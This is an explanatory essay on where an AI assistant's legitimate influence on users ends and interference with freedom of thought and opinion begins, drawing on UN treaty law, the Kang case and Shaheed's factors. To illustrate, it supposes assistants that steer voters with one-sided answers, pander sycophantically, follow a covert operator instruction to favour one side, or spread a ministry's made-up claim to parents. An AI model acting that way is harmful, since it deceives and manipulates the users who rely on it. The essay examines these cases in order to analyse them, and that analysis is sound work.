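# Where legitimate AI influence ends and interference with opinion formation begins

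## The question and the ideas it rests on

Freedom of thought and freedom of opinion are human rights that protect how people form and hold views in their own minds. International law allows no exceptions to either right. Many people now ask AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language, about politics and many other subjects. The answers influence what those people think. Nobody has settled where legitimate influence ends and interference with forming an opinion begins.

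Suppose a voter asks an assistant what a ballot measure on taxes would do. The assistant says that the measure would raise money for schools, that a neighbouring state with a similar tax has seen no fall in employment, and that several well-known economists support it. Every sentence is true, but the reply omits the economists who oppose the measure and an official estimate that small firms would pay much of the tax. Has the assistant informed, persuaded or manipulated the voter?

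Whether an AI's reply counts as informing, persuading or manipulating people affects whether it is legally allowed. Informing people is uncontroversial, and arguments are meant to persuade, but human rights law may forbid a manipulative reply outright.

### The inner and the outer forum

Lawyers distinguish the inner forum (*forum internum*), where people form and hold thoughts, beliefs and opinions, from the outer forum (*forum externum*), where they express or practise them. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, his report to the UN General Assembly as its independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, describes the inner forum as an "inner sanctum" where people develop and exercise their mental faculties. A voter who sits on her sofa weighing up the tax measure is in the inner forum, and she moves to the outer one when she puts a sign in her front garden. Thought and opinion are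 separate rights, but both belong to the inner forum. Shaheed quotes one formula that treats thought as a process and opinion as its result.

Rights in the outer forum are qualified, which means a state may limit them if the law provides for the limit and the limit is necessary to protect public safety, order, health or morals, or the rights of others. For example, a town can stop a campaigner from using a loudspeaker at three in the morning. Rights in the inner forum are absolute, so a state may not limit them for any purpose, even in a public emergency.

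Because the right is absolute, any influence that counts as an interference violates it, however slight the influence or kind the motive. With a qualified right, a court can define interference broadly because it can then ask whether the interference was justified. With an absolute right, whether an influence is a violation depends entirely on what "interference" covers, and Shaheed concedes that the scope of the right remains "largely underdeveloped and poorly understood".

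Some of the reasons are historical. Pin, a professor of comparative law, writes in *Freedom of Thought and Conscience and the Challenges of AI* that jurists long assumed reading or influencing another person's thoughts was impossible as well as unlawful, so they praised freedom of thought but rarely spelled out what it covers. Pin sorts outside influences on thought into physical or psychological coercion, direct action on the brain by chemical or electrical means, and changes to a person's perception of reality. The last can be as mild as emphasizing some information and playing down the rest. Most of the court cases concern coercion or the brain, while AI mainly works on perception. Judges have therefore given the least guidance on cases like the reply about the ballot measure, which stresses some facts and drops others.

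### Ways of changing someone's mind

Philosophers draw finer distinctions between ways of influencing behaviour. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, and arguments about AI often involve two more, deception and nudging. The case of a surgeon who wants a hesitant patient to agree to an operation shows how the five differ.

If she explains the operation and the alternatives, shows him the evidence and answers his questions, she is using rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by giving evidence and arguments that the person can assess. He can weigh what she says and still refuse, with no consequences except those of the illness.

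If she tells him that she will withhold his pain medication until he signs, she is using coercion, which changes what someone thinks or does by force, threat or penalty. Legal definitions vary by country, but Shaheed reports that they generally include force, or a threat that puts the victim in immediate and reasonable fear and so compels him to act against his will. The UN's Human Rights Committee also treats restrictions on access to education, medical care or employment as coercive when a state imposes them on people because of their beliefs.

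Deception is causing, or trying to cause, a false belief. A surgeon deceives her patient if she says that no other treatment exists when one does. She can also deceive the patient without saying anything false, for example by saying "I have never lost a patient in this operation" when she has never performed it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for a subtler kind of influence, one that is slight, non-coercive and deliberately built into a decision so that people will choose better. The surgeon nudges when she says that 90% of patients survive the operation rather than that 10% die. Both statements contain the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients agree to the operation more often when they hear the first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

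Manipulation, the last of the five, is the hardest to define. A working definition is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think is wrong. The surgeon manipulates her patient if she uses guilt to sway him by remarking that a good father would not hesitate, even though she makes no threat and may say nothing false. Other familiar tactics include nagging, exaggerating the advantages of one option, heightening a particular fear, and making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from the observation that manipulation gets people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good arguments also do this, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two and about whether a program without intentions can manipulate anyone.

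Todd and Noggle both discuss getting people to *do* things, while the inner forum concerns what people think. In the ballot measure case, an opinion about the tax usually leads to a vote, but a voter who changes her mind and then stays home on election day has still had her opinion influenced.

The five are also harder to tell apart than the surgeon's example suggests. People still disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Defenders of nudges point out that some framing is unavoidable, since the surgeon has to give one of the two figures first and a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia contains the reply that an effect we cannot avoid having by accident is not therefore acceptable to cause on purpose. Passengers on a packed subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump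 a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

An assistant is in the surgeon's position with every answer, because any answer puts something first and leaves something out. Even a nudge that only provides information might manipulate people through the selection of that information. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste. If selection can manipulate, the reply about the tax could be manipulative even though every sentence in it is true. But selection alone doesn't show that the reply is manipulative, since every summary has to leave things out.

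In discussions of AI, steering means moving a user towards a conclusion that the user did not ask to be moved towards, and sycophancy means an assistant's tendency to say what the user wants to hear. Both depend on the request as much as on the reply. The voter asked what the measure would do, so a reply that makes only the case in favour steers her. If she had asked for the best arguments in favour, the same reply would have done what she wanted. If she had opened by saying how much she liked the measure, it might have been sycophantic. Steering need not be manipulative. A pharmacist who volunteers a warning about a medicine steers the customer, but does so openly and for a good reason.

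### Who shapes an assistant's answer

Behind an AI assistant stands a language model, a system that has learned from enormous quantities of text how to produce more of it. The company that trains the model is the developer. An operator is a business that builds a product on the model, say a bank's help desk or a newspaper's question box, and gives the model instructions that the user may not see. The user is the person who types the question. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it offers ChatGPT directly to the public. (OpenAI's own documents call operators "developers", which invites confusion.)

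Some developers publish a document, generally called a model specification, that sets out how their models are meant to behave. OpenAI first released its version, the Model Spec, in 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Among other things, such a document ranks the people who give the model instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level wins when two conflict. For example, neither operators nor users can lift the hard rule against helping a user make a bomb. But if a user asks the assistant to mock him for fun, it generally will, because his request outranks the default rule against abuse.

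A specification describes how models are meant to behave, and the models fall short of it. OpenAI writes that its text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, that training can lag behind the text, and that training sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with it. The document also covers only the model, not the whole product. Separate features, such as memory and the custom instructions in which users record their preferences, also shape what a user reads.

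The one-sided reply about the tax could have several causes. The developer's training may have biased the model. An operator, perhaps a campaign group that runs a "neutral" voter guide, may have told the model to mention only favourable facts. Or the model may be pandering to something the voter wrote months ago, which the product stored. She could not tell which had happened, because the reply would read the same in each case. Yet the cases differ greatly, both morally and in who could fix the problem.

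### What sets an assistant apart

Advertisements and friends also influence opinions, and societies have long experience with both. An AI assistant differs from each in important ways.

An advertisement usually arrives uninvited, and most adults discount it. An assistant answers on request, which counts in its favour because someone who asks a question has agreed to hear an answer. But she has agreed only to an answer to that question, and she is probably not wary of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that exaggeration probably works best on people who wrongly believe they are getting objective advice.

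An assistant can also remember the user. Advertisers work hard to approximate this through microtargeting, which Pin describes as a company profiling people from their activities online and offline and tailoring messages to their weaknesses, prejudices and preferences. Users of an assistant often volunteer the same information when they ask for help. An assistant can also adapt to each reply, unlike an advertisement. If the voter writes back that she worries about small firms, the next message can address small firms. This adaptability helps an assistant tutor well, but it would also make a biased assistant a formidable campaigner.

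A good friend also answers when asked, remembers and adjusts, but talks to only a few dozen people. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, as reported by Rocha (2026) in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. In February the number was a little over 900 million, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. If only one user in a thousand asked about the same referendum in a given week, 1.2 million people would get their answers from one source. If they asked a million different friends instead, the friends' slants would differ and partly cancel out. A model tends to have the same slant in every conversation, though its answers do vary with the wording of the question, the user's stored preferences and the operator's instructions.

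It is not wrong in itself for an AI assistant to reach many people, as a popular encyclopedia also does. But an assistant answers each user privately, so outsiders have a harder time spotting a slant than they do with an encyclopedia, where anyone can read the disputed page and complain.

### What a usable criterion must do

Law, philosophy and AI developers' documents all contain tests for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable influence. A test that an assistant could follow has to meet three requirements.

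A test for legitimate AI influence must separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. The principle "respect the user's autonomy" decides very little because nearly everyone accepts it. Someone defending a one-sided reply to a voter's question about a ballot measure and someone criticising that reply could both agree with it. A better test would let people determine whether the reply is acceptable when the voter asked what the measure would do, and whether the answer changes when she asked for the case in favour. Two people who applied the test to the same conversation should usually agree.

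An assistant must also be able to apply the test during a conversation. OpenAI observes that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation, her intent or what she will do with the answer. It cannot tell whether the voter will read the opposing leaflet, whether its reply changed her mind, or whether a million other voters received the same slant. A test that depends on such effects may work well for a court or a regulator, which has time to gather evidence, but it doesn't help an assistant decide how to answer. The assistant can check what the user asked, whether its own statements are true, which relevant facts it is about to leave out, and whose instructions it is following.

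Finally, the test must not forbid ordinary argument. Others influence our thoughts all the time. Shaheed gives the examples of parents coaxing their children to eat healthily, companies advertising, and governments nudging citizens towards organ donation. Freedom of thought does not "shield the individual from the thoughts of others", in the words of one submission to his inquiry. An assistant that would not tell a user he had misread the evidence, for fear of interfering with his thinking, would be a poor assistant and would not protect his freedom of thought.

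This requirement is the hardest to meet if the right is absolute. If someone defines manipulation as every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and holds that manipulation is always wrong, then no influence except rational persuasion is ever legitimate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. Few people would accept that conclusion. An absolute right makes all manipulation wrong, so only the definition of manipulation can limit what the right prohibits. A narrow definition may allow the one-sided reply about the tax, but one wide enough to cover that reply may also make a vivid example, a word of encouragement or the choice of which fact to put first a human rights violation.

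## What the absolute protection of thought and opinion covers

### The treaty texts

Both rights come mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (United Nations, 1966), a treaty that binds the states that join it. Article 18(1) gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 18(2) forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. Article 18(3) lets states limit the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief but provides for no limits on thought. Article 19(1) reads in full, "Everyone shall have the right to hold opinions without interference." Article 19(2) separately protects freedom of expression, which states may restrict under the conditions in 19(3).

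Neither article contains the word "absolute". Lawyers infer absolute protection from what Article 18(3) leaves out, and the UN Human Rights Committee, the panel of experts that monitors the Covenant, agrees. Its *General comment No. 22* (1993), an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, allows no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience, and gives the holding of opinions the same unconditional protection.

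Article 4 lets a state suspend some of its obligations in a public emergency (called derogation), but article 4(2) lists rights that it may never suspend. The list includes freedom of thought but not freedom of opinion. The UN Human Rights Committee addressed this omission in *General comment No. 34* (2011), reasoning that no emergency could make it necessary to suspend freedom of opinion. It also ruled out reservations to article 19(1), meaning that a state cannot join the treaty but decline to accept that provision.

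The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the second part (public) of the 2678th meeting* (2010) contains a short dispute among members over whether the protection of opinion should be absolute. Ruth Wedgwood argued that a state might want to keep Nazis out of its police force and should be free to enter a reservation allowing it to do so. Nigel Rodley replied that her example was about expression, not opinion, and the Committee kept the absolute wording. To keep the right absolute, its defenders often have to classify hard cases as expression, as Rodley did, because states may weigh expression against other interests.

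The protection of opinion is less clear in Europe. *The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) explains that article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights has the same structure as article 18. Its first paragraph lists thought, conscience and religion, and its second permits limits only on manifesting religion or belief. But article 10 makes the freedom to hold opinions part of freedom of expression, and its clause on restrictions applies to the whole article. On the text alone, article 9 is therefore the better basis in Europe for claiming absolute protection for an opinion.

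Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights protects one combined right to "freedom of thought and expression", so the limits in article 13(2) appear to apply to thought as well. Shaheed reads the article as making freedom of thought less than absolute. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, takes it to mean that people receiving information are protected from "unlawful or unjustified interference". This wording implies that some interference can be justified.

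### Thought, opinion and the word "interference"

The Covenant's drafters spent little time on how thought differs from opinion. They described the two as complementary and close in meaning, but not identical. The difference matters for the voter who asks an assistant about the ballot measure, because a one-sided reply may distort her reasoning even if she reaches the opinion she would have formed anyway.

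The two articles also word their prohibitions differently. Article 18(2) forbids coercion and mentions only religion and belief, though scholars extend it to thought, reasoning that people arrive at their beliefs by thinking. Article 19(1) forbids interference, which is much broader in ordinary English. For example, a neighbour who keeps hiding someone's newspaper interferes with that person's reading without coercing them.

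The UN Human Rights Committee has made little use of the broader word "interference". The violations it lists under freedom of opinion are all forms of pressure or punishment: making it a crime to hold an opinion, harassing, intimidating, stigmatising or jailing people for their opinions, and trying to coerce anyone into holding or not holding one. One member, Christine Chanet, went further in the 2009 debate and said that article 19(1) was aimed at cases where a third party tries to find out someone's opinion. On her reading, the right mainly protects privacy and would hardly apply to persuasion.

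In an early draft, *Draft general comment No. 34*, O'Flaherty (2010) wrote that the right "does not impede normal discourse" aimed at changing people's minds but prohibits any coerced effort to shape their opinions. By October of that year, the UN Human Rights Committee had a draft without the words about normal discourse, and no later version restored them. The members may have thought the point too obvious to state. Still, the sentence would have put a line between persuasion and interference into an official text, and lawyers could have debated what "normal" means. Without it, they have to infer the line from a list of coercive acts.

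A passage about schools is the closest the UN Human Rights Committee's earlier comment comes to judging how someone presents information. It says that state schools may teach the general history of religions and ethics if they do so in a "neutral and objective way", but that instruction in one particular religion is incompatible with the Covenant unless families can opt out. So the Committee can find a rights problem in one-sided teaching even where nobody makes a threat. However, the passage rests on the rights of parents under article 18(4) and concerns children who have to be in the classroom, so applying it to an adult who asks a chatbot about a tax would be a stretch.

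### Four attributes of the right

Shaheed's report to the General Assembly was the first substantive study of freedom of thought at the UN since 1948. In it, he proposed four possible attributes of the right.

People need not reveal their thoughts, as the Committee had already said in its comment on article 18. The European Court of Human Rights has described an intention to vote for a particular party as a thought within the inner forum, so an official who forced our voter to disclose how she meant to vote would violate the right.

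Nobody may punish people for their thoughts, including fantasies and intentions they never act on, or for thoughts wrongly attributed to them. A government violates a clerk's freedom of thought if it dismisses her because its software infers from her browsing that she supports the opposition, even if the inference is wrong.

The right protects people from impermissible alteration of their thoughts, which Shaheed divides into coercion, modification and manipulation. Modification means acting directly on the chemistry or function of the brain without free and informed consent, so doctors who use deep brain stimulation on a patient who has agreed to it do not violate the right. Manipulation works by taking control of a person's psychological processes, and Shaheed offers factors for recognising it, such as concealment and an imbalance of power. He reports only that a "growing body of legal scholarship"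 supports including manipulation. The Committee on the Rights of the Child, another UN body, goes further for children. It has urged states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought, and it mentioned automated filtering of information.

States should foster an environment in which people can think freely, for example by giving them access to information. It is uncertain what this duty requires, and some of the people Shaheed consulted feared that governments would use it to justify controlling the media or running re-education campaigns. In the one relevant decision, Nurbek Toktakunov had asked Kyrgyzstan for its death penalty statistics, and the Human Rights Committee upheld his request under "freedom of thought and expression", a phrase that echoes the American Convention.

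The reply about the ballot measure involves the third attribute, protection from impermissible alteration. Whether the reply violates that protection depends on what counts as "impermissible", which Shaheed leaves to case-by-case judgement.

### Kang and the shortage of cases

Case law does not help much with that judgement. More than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, yet courts rarely apply it. The Human Rights Committee twice found a violation of freedom of expression and then declined to consider freedom of thought, and Shaheed finds that the European Court of Human Rights similarly sidesteps the right. One reason is the old assumption that nobody could reach into another person's mind. O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest another, which is that lawyers may think other rights, such as privacy, expression and the ban on torture, already cover the cases that arise.

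The main exception is the UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003). In the 1980s, Kang handed out pamphlets criticising South Korea's military government and illegally visited North Korea. Security agents arrested him in July 1985 and interrogated him for 36 days, and he confessed to spying after what he described as torture. A Seoul court relied on the confession and sentenced him to life in prison. Prison officials classified him as a communist, a label he rejected, and put him under the "ideology conversion system", which offered prisoners better treatment and a better chance of parole if they changed their political opinions. Kang refused to convert and spent 13 years in solitary confinement.

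The Committee found violations of articles 18(1) and 19(1), each together with article 26, which bans discrimination. It called the system coercive even though the system worked by offering benefits. That seems right, since for a man in solitary confinement a reward for converting is also a penalty for refusing. In 1998 South Korea replaced the system with an oath to obey the law, and argued that the oath involved no compulsion. The Committee found that the oath preserved the coercive character of the old system.

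This is the leading case on the inner forum, where protection is absolute, yet the Committee used reasoning that belongs to the outer forum. It observed that South Korea had "failed to justify" the system as necessary for any of the purposes for which articles 18 and 19 allow limits, and it described the system as a restriction on expressing and manifesting beliefs. Those purposes can justify limits only in the outer forum. If nothing can justify interfering with an opinion, it should not have mattered whether South Korea had a justification. Perhaps the members were careless, or perhaps they found it easier to treat an attempt to change a man's mind as a restriction on what he could say.

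In its later general comment, the Committee did cite *Kang* for a flat prohibition on coercing opinions, with no mention of possible justifications. So the case firmly supports the rule that a state may not use prison conditions to change people's politics. It gives little guidance on influence without pressure, because Kang could not leave and his jailers controlled his daily life, whereas the voter can close the window and ask someone else.

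### What counts as a thought

Kang's political convictions were thoughts by any definition. Other cases are harder, and international law does not define "thought". The drafting records of the main treaties do not discuss its meaning, and some people claim that the drafters left the word vague on purpose so that its meaning could develop with science.

Part of the dispute is whether thought includes emotions. The legal scholar Nita Farahany told Shaheed's inquiry that thoughts are products of the mind with rich or substantive content, unlike emotions, inclinations and preferences. Others reply that emotions are part of thinking because they incline people towards one conclusion over another. If the right does not cover emotions, a campaigner who appeals to a voter's fear of unemployment affects something protected only once the fear has changed the voter's reasoning.

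The European institutions have read article 9 both broadly and narrowly. In *Salonen v. Finland* the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to screen cases for the Court, accepted that parents' wish to give their daughter a particular name was a "thought". The Court has since repeated that article 9 covers only views that reach "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". That threshold probably excludes a preference for tea over coffee but not a view about taxation.

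The dispute is also about where thinking takes place. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers hold that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head. For instance, a notebook can serve as the memory of someone with dementia. Clark adds that the aid must be readily available and that the person must accept what it provides more or less automatically. O'Callaghan and colleagues report that the philosopher Adam Carter goes further and argues that anyone who tampers with such an aid manipulates the thoughts themselves.

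A user who consults an assistant about everything and rarely checks its answers might satisfy Clark's conditions. On Carter's view, a developer that quietly changed the assistant's slant would then be doing something closer to altering her memory than to arguing with her. The idea remains controversial in philosophy and fits awkwardly with the law. Shaheed warns that extending absolute protection to forms of expression would cause complications, including in the justice system. McCarthy-Jones (2024), in *Freedom of thought is threatened by states, big tech and even ourselves*, mentions murder trials in which lawyers cited the accused's search for "chloroform", which the police could never lawfully examine if searches counted as thoughts.

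McCarthy-Jones, who also worked on the paper with O'Callaghan, nevertheless proposes absolute protection for "thoughtspeech", his word for thinking aloud with others in a good-faith search for the truth. His reason is that people often find out what they think by talking. Much of what people type to AI assistants would arguably qualify. He concedes that some speakers would use the idea as cover for hate speech, and that courts would have to decide who was acting in good faith.

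None of these disputes is close to being resolved. But a wider definition brings more everyday activity under a right that allows no exceptions, which makes the meaning of "interference" more important.

### The difficulty that absoluteness creates

The central difficulty follows from two premises that almost everyone in this field accepts.

1. No purpose can justify interfering with the inner forum.
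2. Other people change our thoughts constantly, and the law allows them to.
3. Therefore "interference" cannot mean simply changing what someone thinks. It must mean changing it in certain ways, and the definition has to specify which.

The Covenant's drafters accepted the second premise when they reasoned that coercion "should not be construed as applying to moral or intellectual persuasion". Strong supporters of the right also accept the conclusion. *Freedom of Thought* (Alegre and Shull, 2024), a report for the Canadian think tank CIGI, compares the right to the prohibitions on torture and slavery, but adds that not every influence on our thinking violates it. The report calls for the Human Rights Committee to publish a new general comment that would help courts and regulators tell lawful influence from unlawful manipulation.

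Courts would then have to rely on the definition of interference alone to decide which influences to allow. Suppose a government puts frightening photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, and they work on smokers' fear more than on their reason. If the right were qualified, a court could call the photographs an interference and then ask whether protecting health justified them. Under an absolute right, it can allow them only by holding that they are not an interference at all. Now suppose a party uses equally frightening pictures to turn voters against a minority. To forbid these, a court would have to explain why they interfere when the lung photographs do not. The obvious explanations are that smoking really is dangerous and that the government has a good aim. But an absolute right is supposed to exclude any consideration of the aim, so the court would still be weighing the public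 interest when it decided what counts as interference.

This makes the weighing harder to see and to challenge. When a state restricts expression, it has to show that the restriction has a legal basis, serves a permitted purpose, and is necessary and proportionate. Defining what counts as interference requires no such justification. A person who complains about an influence on her thinking must first prove that it was an interference, and if she fails, the state never has to justify its conduct.

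Freedom of expression is another reason to define interference narrowly. O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that if one person's right to be free from impermissible influence conflicts with another's right to speak, the first must prevail because it is absolute. A broad definition of interference would therefore silence a good deal of speech. It would also harm free thought, because people need to hear what others say to think well.

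McCarthy-Jones suggests that alphabetical ballots arguably violate voters' freedom of thought, which illustrates how far a broad definition could reach. The candidate listed first on a ballot gains a small but measurable advantage, partly because people tend to prefer the first item on a list. Some US states therefore rotate the order between districts, while Britain lists candidates alphabetically. Rotation cancels out the effect across the electorate, but each voter still sees one name first, so if the order interferes with her thinking, rotation does not stop it. Taken literally, an absolute individual right would therefore rule out any printed list of candidates.

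### Proposals for limiting the right

Ligthart (2025), in *What is thought, or what should it be?*, proposes narrowing the meaning of "thought". He defends what he calls the Moderate view, on which the right primarily covers thoughts that greatly affect how a person lives. He points out that early versions of article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Covenant's predecessor, protected only religion and conscience, and that the drafters added "thought" to cover philosophical, political and scientific views. He also relies on the European Court's formula about cogency and seriousness.

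The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz, whose work did much to revive the right, answers that the Court developed its formula in cases about outward conduct, such as claims to exemption from general rules. The formula keeps these exemptions rare, he argues, but a thought that stays in someone's head seldom harms anybody, so it needs no such filter. Ligthart replies that article 10, not article 9, protects the outward expression of thought, so the Court can only mean inner thought when it applies its formula to "freedom of thought". This is a good textual point, though he admits that the Court has never applied the formula in a case about inner thought and that there may be good reasons to protect the inner forum more broadly. The Human Rights Committee describes the freedom as covering thought "on all matters".

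A narrow scope does not remove the difficulty, whichever reading of the text is right. It excludes trivial thoughts, such as those about socks and tea, but keeps political opinions at the centre of the protected area, and politics is where people most often try to change one another's minds. A political canvasser, for example, is trying to influence the sort of thought that the Moderate view protects.

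Bublitz would keep the definition of "thought" broad but require an interference to reach a certain level of seriousness. Ligthart has come to find this approach promising and says courts could learn from article 3 of the European Convention, which absolutely bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The European Court applies that ban only to treatment above a "minimum level of severity", which depends on the treatment's physical and mental effects, the victim's age, sex and health, and the context. Ligthart and a colleague have suggested similar factors for thought: the mental impact of an influence, the method behind it, the person's vulnerability, and the context.

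Applying a threshold also involves weighing, but a court can weigh how intrusive a method was and how vulnerable the person was without asking whether the cause was good. That would keep the aim out of the definition, as long as judges did not bring it back in as "context". The method also has to count for more than the size of the effect, since a book can change a reader's whole view of the world and nobody thinks its author has violated the reader's rights.

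One problem with using a seriousness threshold for assistants is that it applies to each person separately. The one-sided reply about the tax influences any single voter only mildly. But if a million voters receive the same slant, it may decide the referendum even if its effect on each voter stays below the threshold.

Other rights may cover such cases. Article 8 of the European Convention, on private life, gives qualified protection against intrusions on body and mind that are not severe enough to fall under article 3. Freedom of thought could likewise be a narrow absolute right, supplemented by qualified rights to privacy, mental integrity and expression. An influence outside the absolute right would still need a justification if it interfered with one of the qualified rights. The UN Human Rights Committee already accepts that a state may restrict speech to protect voters from intimidation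 or coercion, as long as the restriction does not impede political debate.

The advantage of this arrangement is that it lowers the stakes of drawing the line, because people still have other protections if a court keeps the core small. It also lets judges weigh interests openly where weighing is appropriate. Its weakness is that the surrounding rights give uneven protection. Privacy has extensive case law, but mostly protects people against others finding things out. Mental integrity, which the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union protects, would suit manipulation better, but it is a fairly new right and courts have not yet explained whether it covers manipulation. Judges may also never reach the core, as happened when the Human Rights Committee stopped at freedom of expression.

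The most drastic proposal is to make the protection less than absolute. McCarthy-Jones imagines a government that holds a man suspected of planting a nuclear bomb in a city and has a machine that can read the bomb's location from his brain. Many people would want the government to use it. Bublitz has speculated about "zones of restricted freedom of thought" in places vulnerable to terrorism, such as airports, where the state could lawfully look into people's minds. The American Convention shows that a human rights treaty can protect thought without making the protection absolute.

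These examples concern reading thoughts, however, and don't show that anyone should be allowed to alter them. It is much harder to think of an emergency in which a government needs to change its citizens' political opinions by illegitimate means. Governments that do this will always claim an emergency, and South Korea defended its treatment of Kang by pointing to espionage and terrorism. René Cassin, the French delegate who helped to put "thought" into the Universal Declaration, worried that the right would erode indirectly without unconditional protection. His worry still seems stronger than the case for exceptions when the issue is altering opinions.

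### Misuse and bans

The right's absoluteness also makes it tempting to misuse. McCarthy-Jones warns that activists could try to silence their political opponents by claiming that the opponents' speech manipulates people's thoughts. If a court accepted this claim, it could not balance the right against the opponents' freedom of expression. A government could make the same claim about an AI assistant that criticised it. A vaguer definition of manipulation increases the risk, since almost any effective political message appeals to some bias or emotion.

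Alegre, a human rights lawyer, sees the same feature as the right's great advantage. Disputes about privacy and data end in a balance between interests, which companies and governments can argue about indefinitely. With an absolute right, lawmakers can ban a practice in every field, no matter who uses it or why. Alegre has argued that they should be ready to do this before they have proof of harm. She cites subliminal advertising on television, which many countries banned without first settling whether it worked. Her main targets are systems that infer people's emotions and personalities from their data and use the results to influence them.

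The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Subliminal advertising is a good candidate for a ban because a regulator can recognise the technique without judging the message. An image shown too briefly to notice is equally unlawful in an advertisement for vegetables and in one for a political party. A censor would find it hard to use such a ban to suppress particular opinions, but could easily do so with a ban on "manipulative political content", which would bear out McCarthy-Jones's warning.

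Assistants influence people mostly through ordinary sentences, so the technique is harder to isolate. A ban on one-sided answers would also stop an assistant from giving a voter the case for one side when she asks for it. But a rule could still describe some practices without referring to the opinion they promote. For example, it could describe an operator advertising a neutral voter guide while secretly instructing the model to favour one side, whichever side that is.

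### What absoluteness adds

Although much depends on how interference is defined, calling the right absolute still makes a practical difference, because once an influence counts as interference, a good purpose cannot justify it.

Suppose a health ministry's assistant tells hesitant parents that every other family in their street has vaccinated its children, a claim the ministry has made up. Vaccination rates rise, and some children who would have died of measles live. If freedom of thought were a qualified right, the ministry could argue that the campaign was lawful and protected health, and that gentler methods had failed. It might well win. Under an absolute right, the only question is whether the made-up claim interfered with the parents' thinking. If it did, the ministry has violated their rights, even though the campaign saved lives. Whether a private company would be bound in the same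 way is a separate legal question, but the reasoning would follow the same steps.

The people most likely to interfere with how others form opinions are often sure they are right, and this rule is meant for them. A developer may be convinced, perhaps correctly, that the tax measure would be good for the schools. Because the right is absolute, the developer has to decide whether a way of influencing voters is acceptable before considering how good the measure is, and keep to that decision even when the vote looks close.

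## Legal tests for telling persuasion from interference

A developer needs a test to judge, separately from the tax measure, how it influences voters. Lawyers have proposed several, mostly with brainwashing, advertising or missionaries in mind, so the tests need some adapting for a chat assistant.

### Coercion, modification and manipulation

Coercion is the easiest of Shaheed's three kinds of impermissible alteration to recognise in a conversation. An assistant doesn't threaten anyone by answering a question about a tax, but it could deliver a threat for somebody else, for example if a benefits office had its assistant warn claimants that criticising the minister would delay their payments.

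Modification requires direct action on the brain, which a chat assistant has no means of taking. Some scholars count forcing psychoactive drugs on a person as modification. Shaheed also mentions optogenetics, which uses light to control individual neurons and might one day let someone remove another person's memories.

The Covenant's drafters permitted honest argument by excluding persuasion from coercion, but they said little about influence that is neither, such as manipulation. In *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity*, Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024) searched the preparatory records of the Universal Declaration, the Covenant and the European Convention for guidance on modern manipulation and concluded that they do not provide enough.

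Shaheed cites one scholarly definition of manipulation as "interference with the processes of understanding" that leads people to form biased mental models. This definition is broad enough to cover a bad textbook. The four factors he suggests courts consider are more useful.

### Shaheed's four factors

On consent, a court would ask whether the person agreed to the practice, openly or tacitly, and whether she was able to agree and did so freely and with enough information. Our voter opened the chatbot herself, so she agreed to receive an answer. Her consent to persuasion is weak, because she asked what the measure would do and had no reason to expect an argument for it. Accepting the terms of service when she installed the app adds little to that consent. If she types "talk me into it", her consent is about as strong as it can be, and the assistant can see it in her message.

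A court can't infer interference from a lack of consent. A colleague who starts an argument about taxes over lunch has not asked permission, and nobody thinks he needs it. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, doubt that giving someone a persuasive argument infringes her mental integrity, even if she never agreed to hear it. Consent can still excuse an influence that would otherwise look doubtful.

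The test for concealment is whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence. Shaheed's examples are whether an advertisement or government campaign is clearly labeled, and whether a platform tells users when and why it removed or displayed something. Most people who use a chatbot know that they are talking to an AI, but they usually don't know which way it leans or whether an operator has told it to lean. A notice reading "You are chatting with an AI" gives them neither piece of information.

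This factor works well for a campaign group that runs a "neutral" voter guide and secretly instructs the model to favour one side. It works badly when the slant comes from training and the developer has never noticed it. Shaheed asks about *intended* influence, and in that case nobody intended any, even though the voter reads the same words. Disclosure is also a limited remedy. A labelled advertisement can still terrify people, and a good teacher chooses her examples carefully without announcing why. Whether manipulation is wrong because it is hidden is a philosophical question.

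Asymmetrical power does not by itself show manipulation, since it is present in every conversation with an AI assistant. The assistant has more information than most users on most subjects, writes faster, and may have a record of what they said last month. Apart from speed, a doctor has the same advantages over a patient, and a test based on the imbalance alone would make all expert advice suspect.

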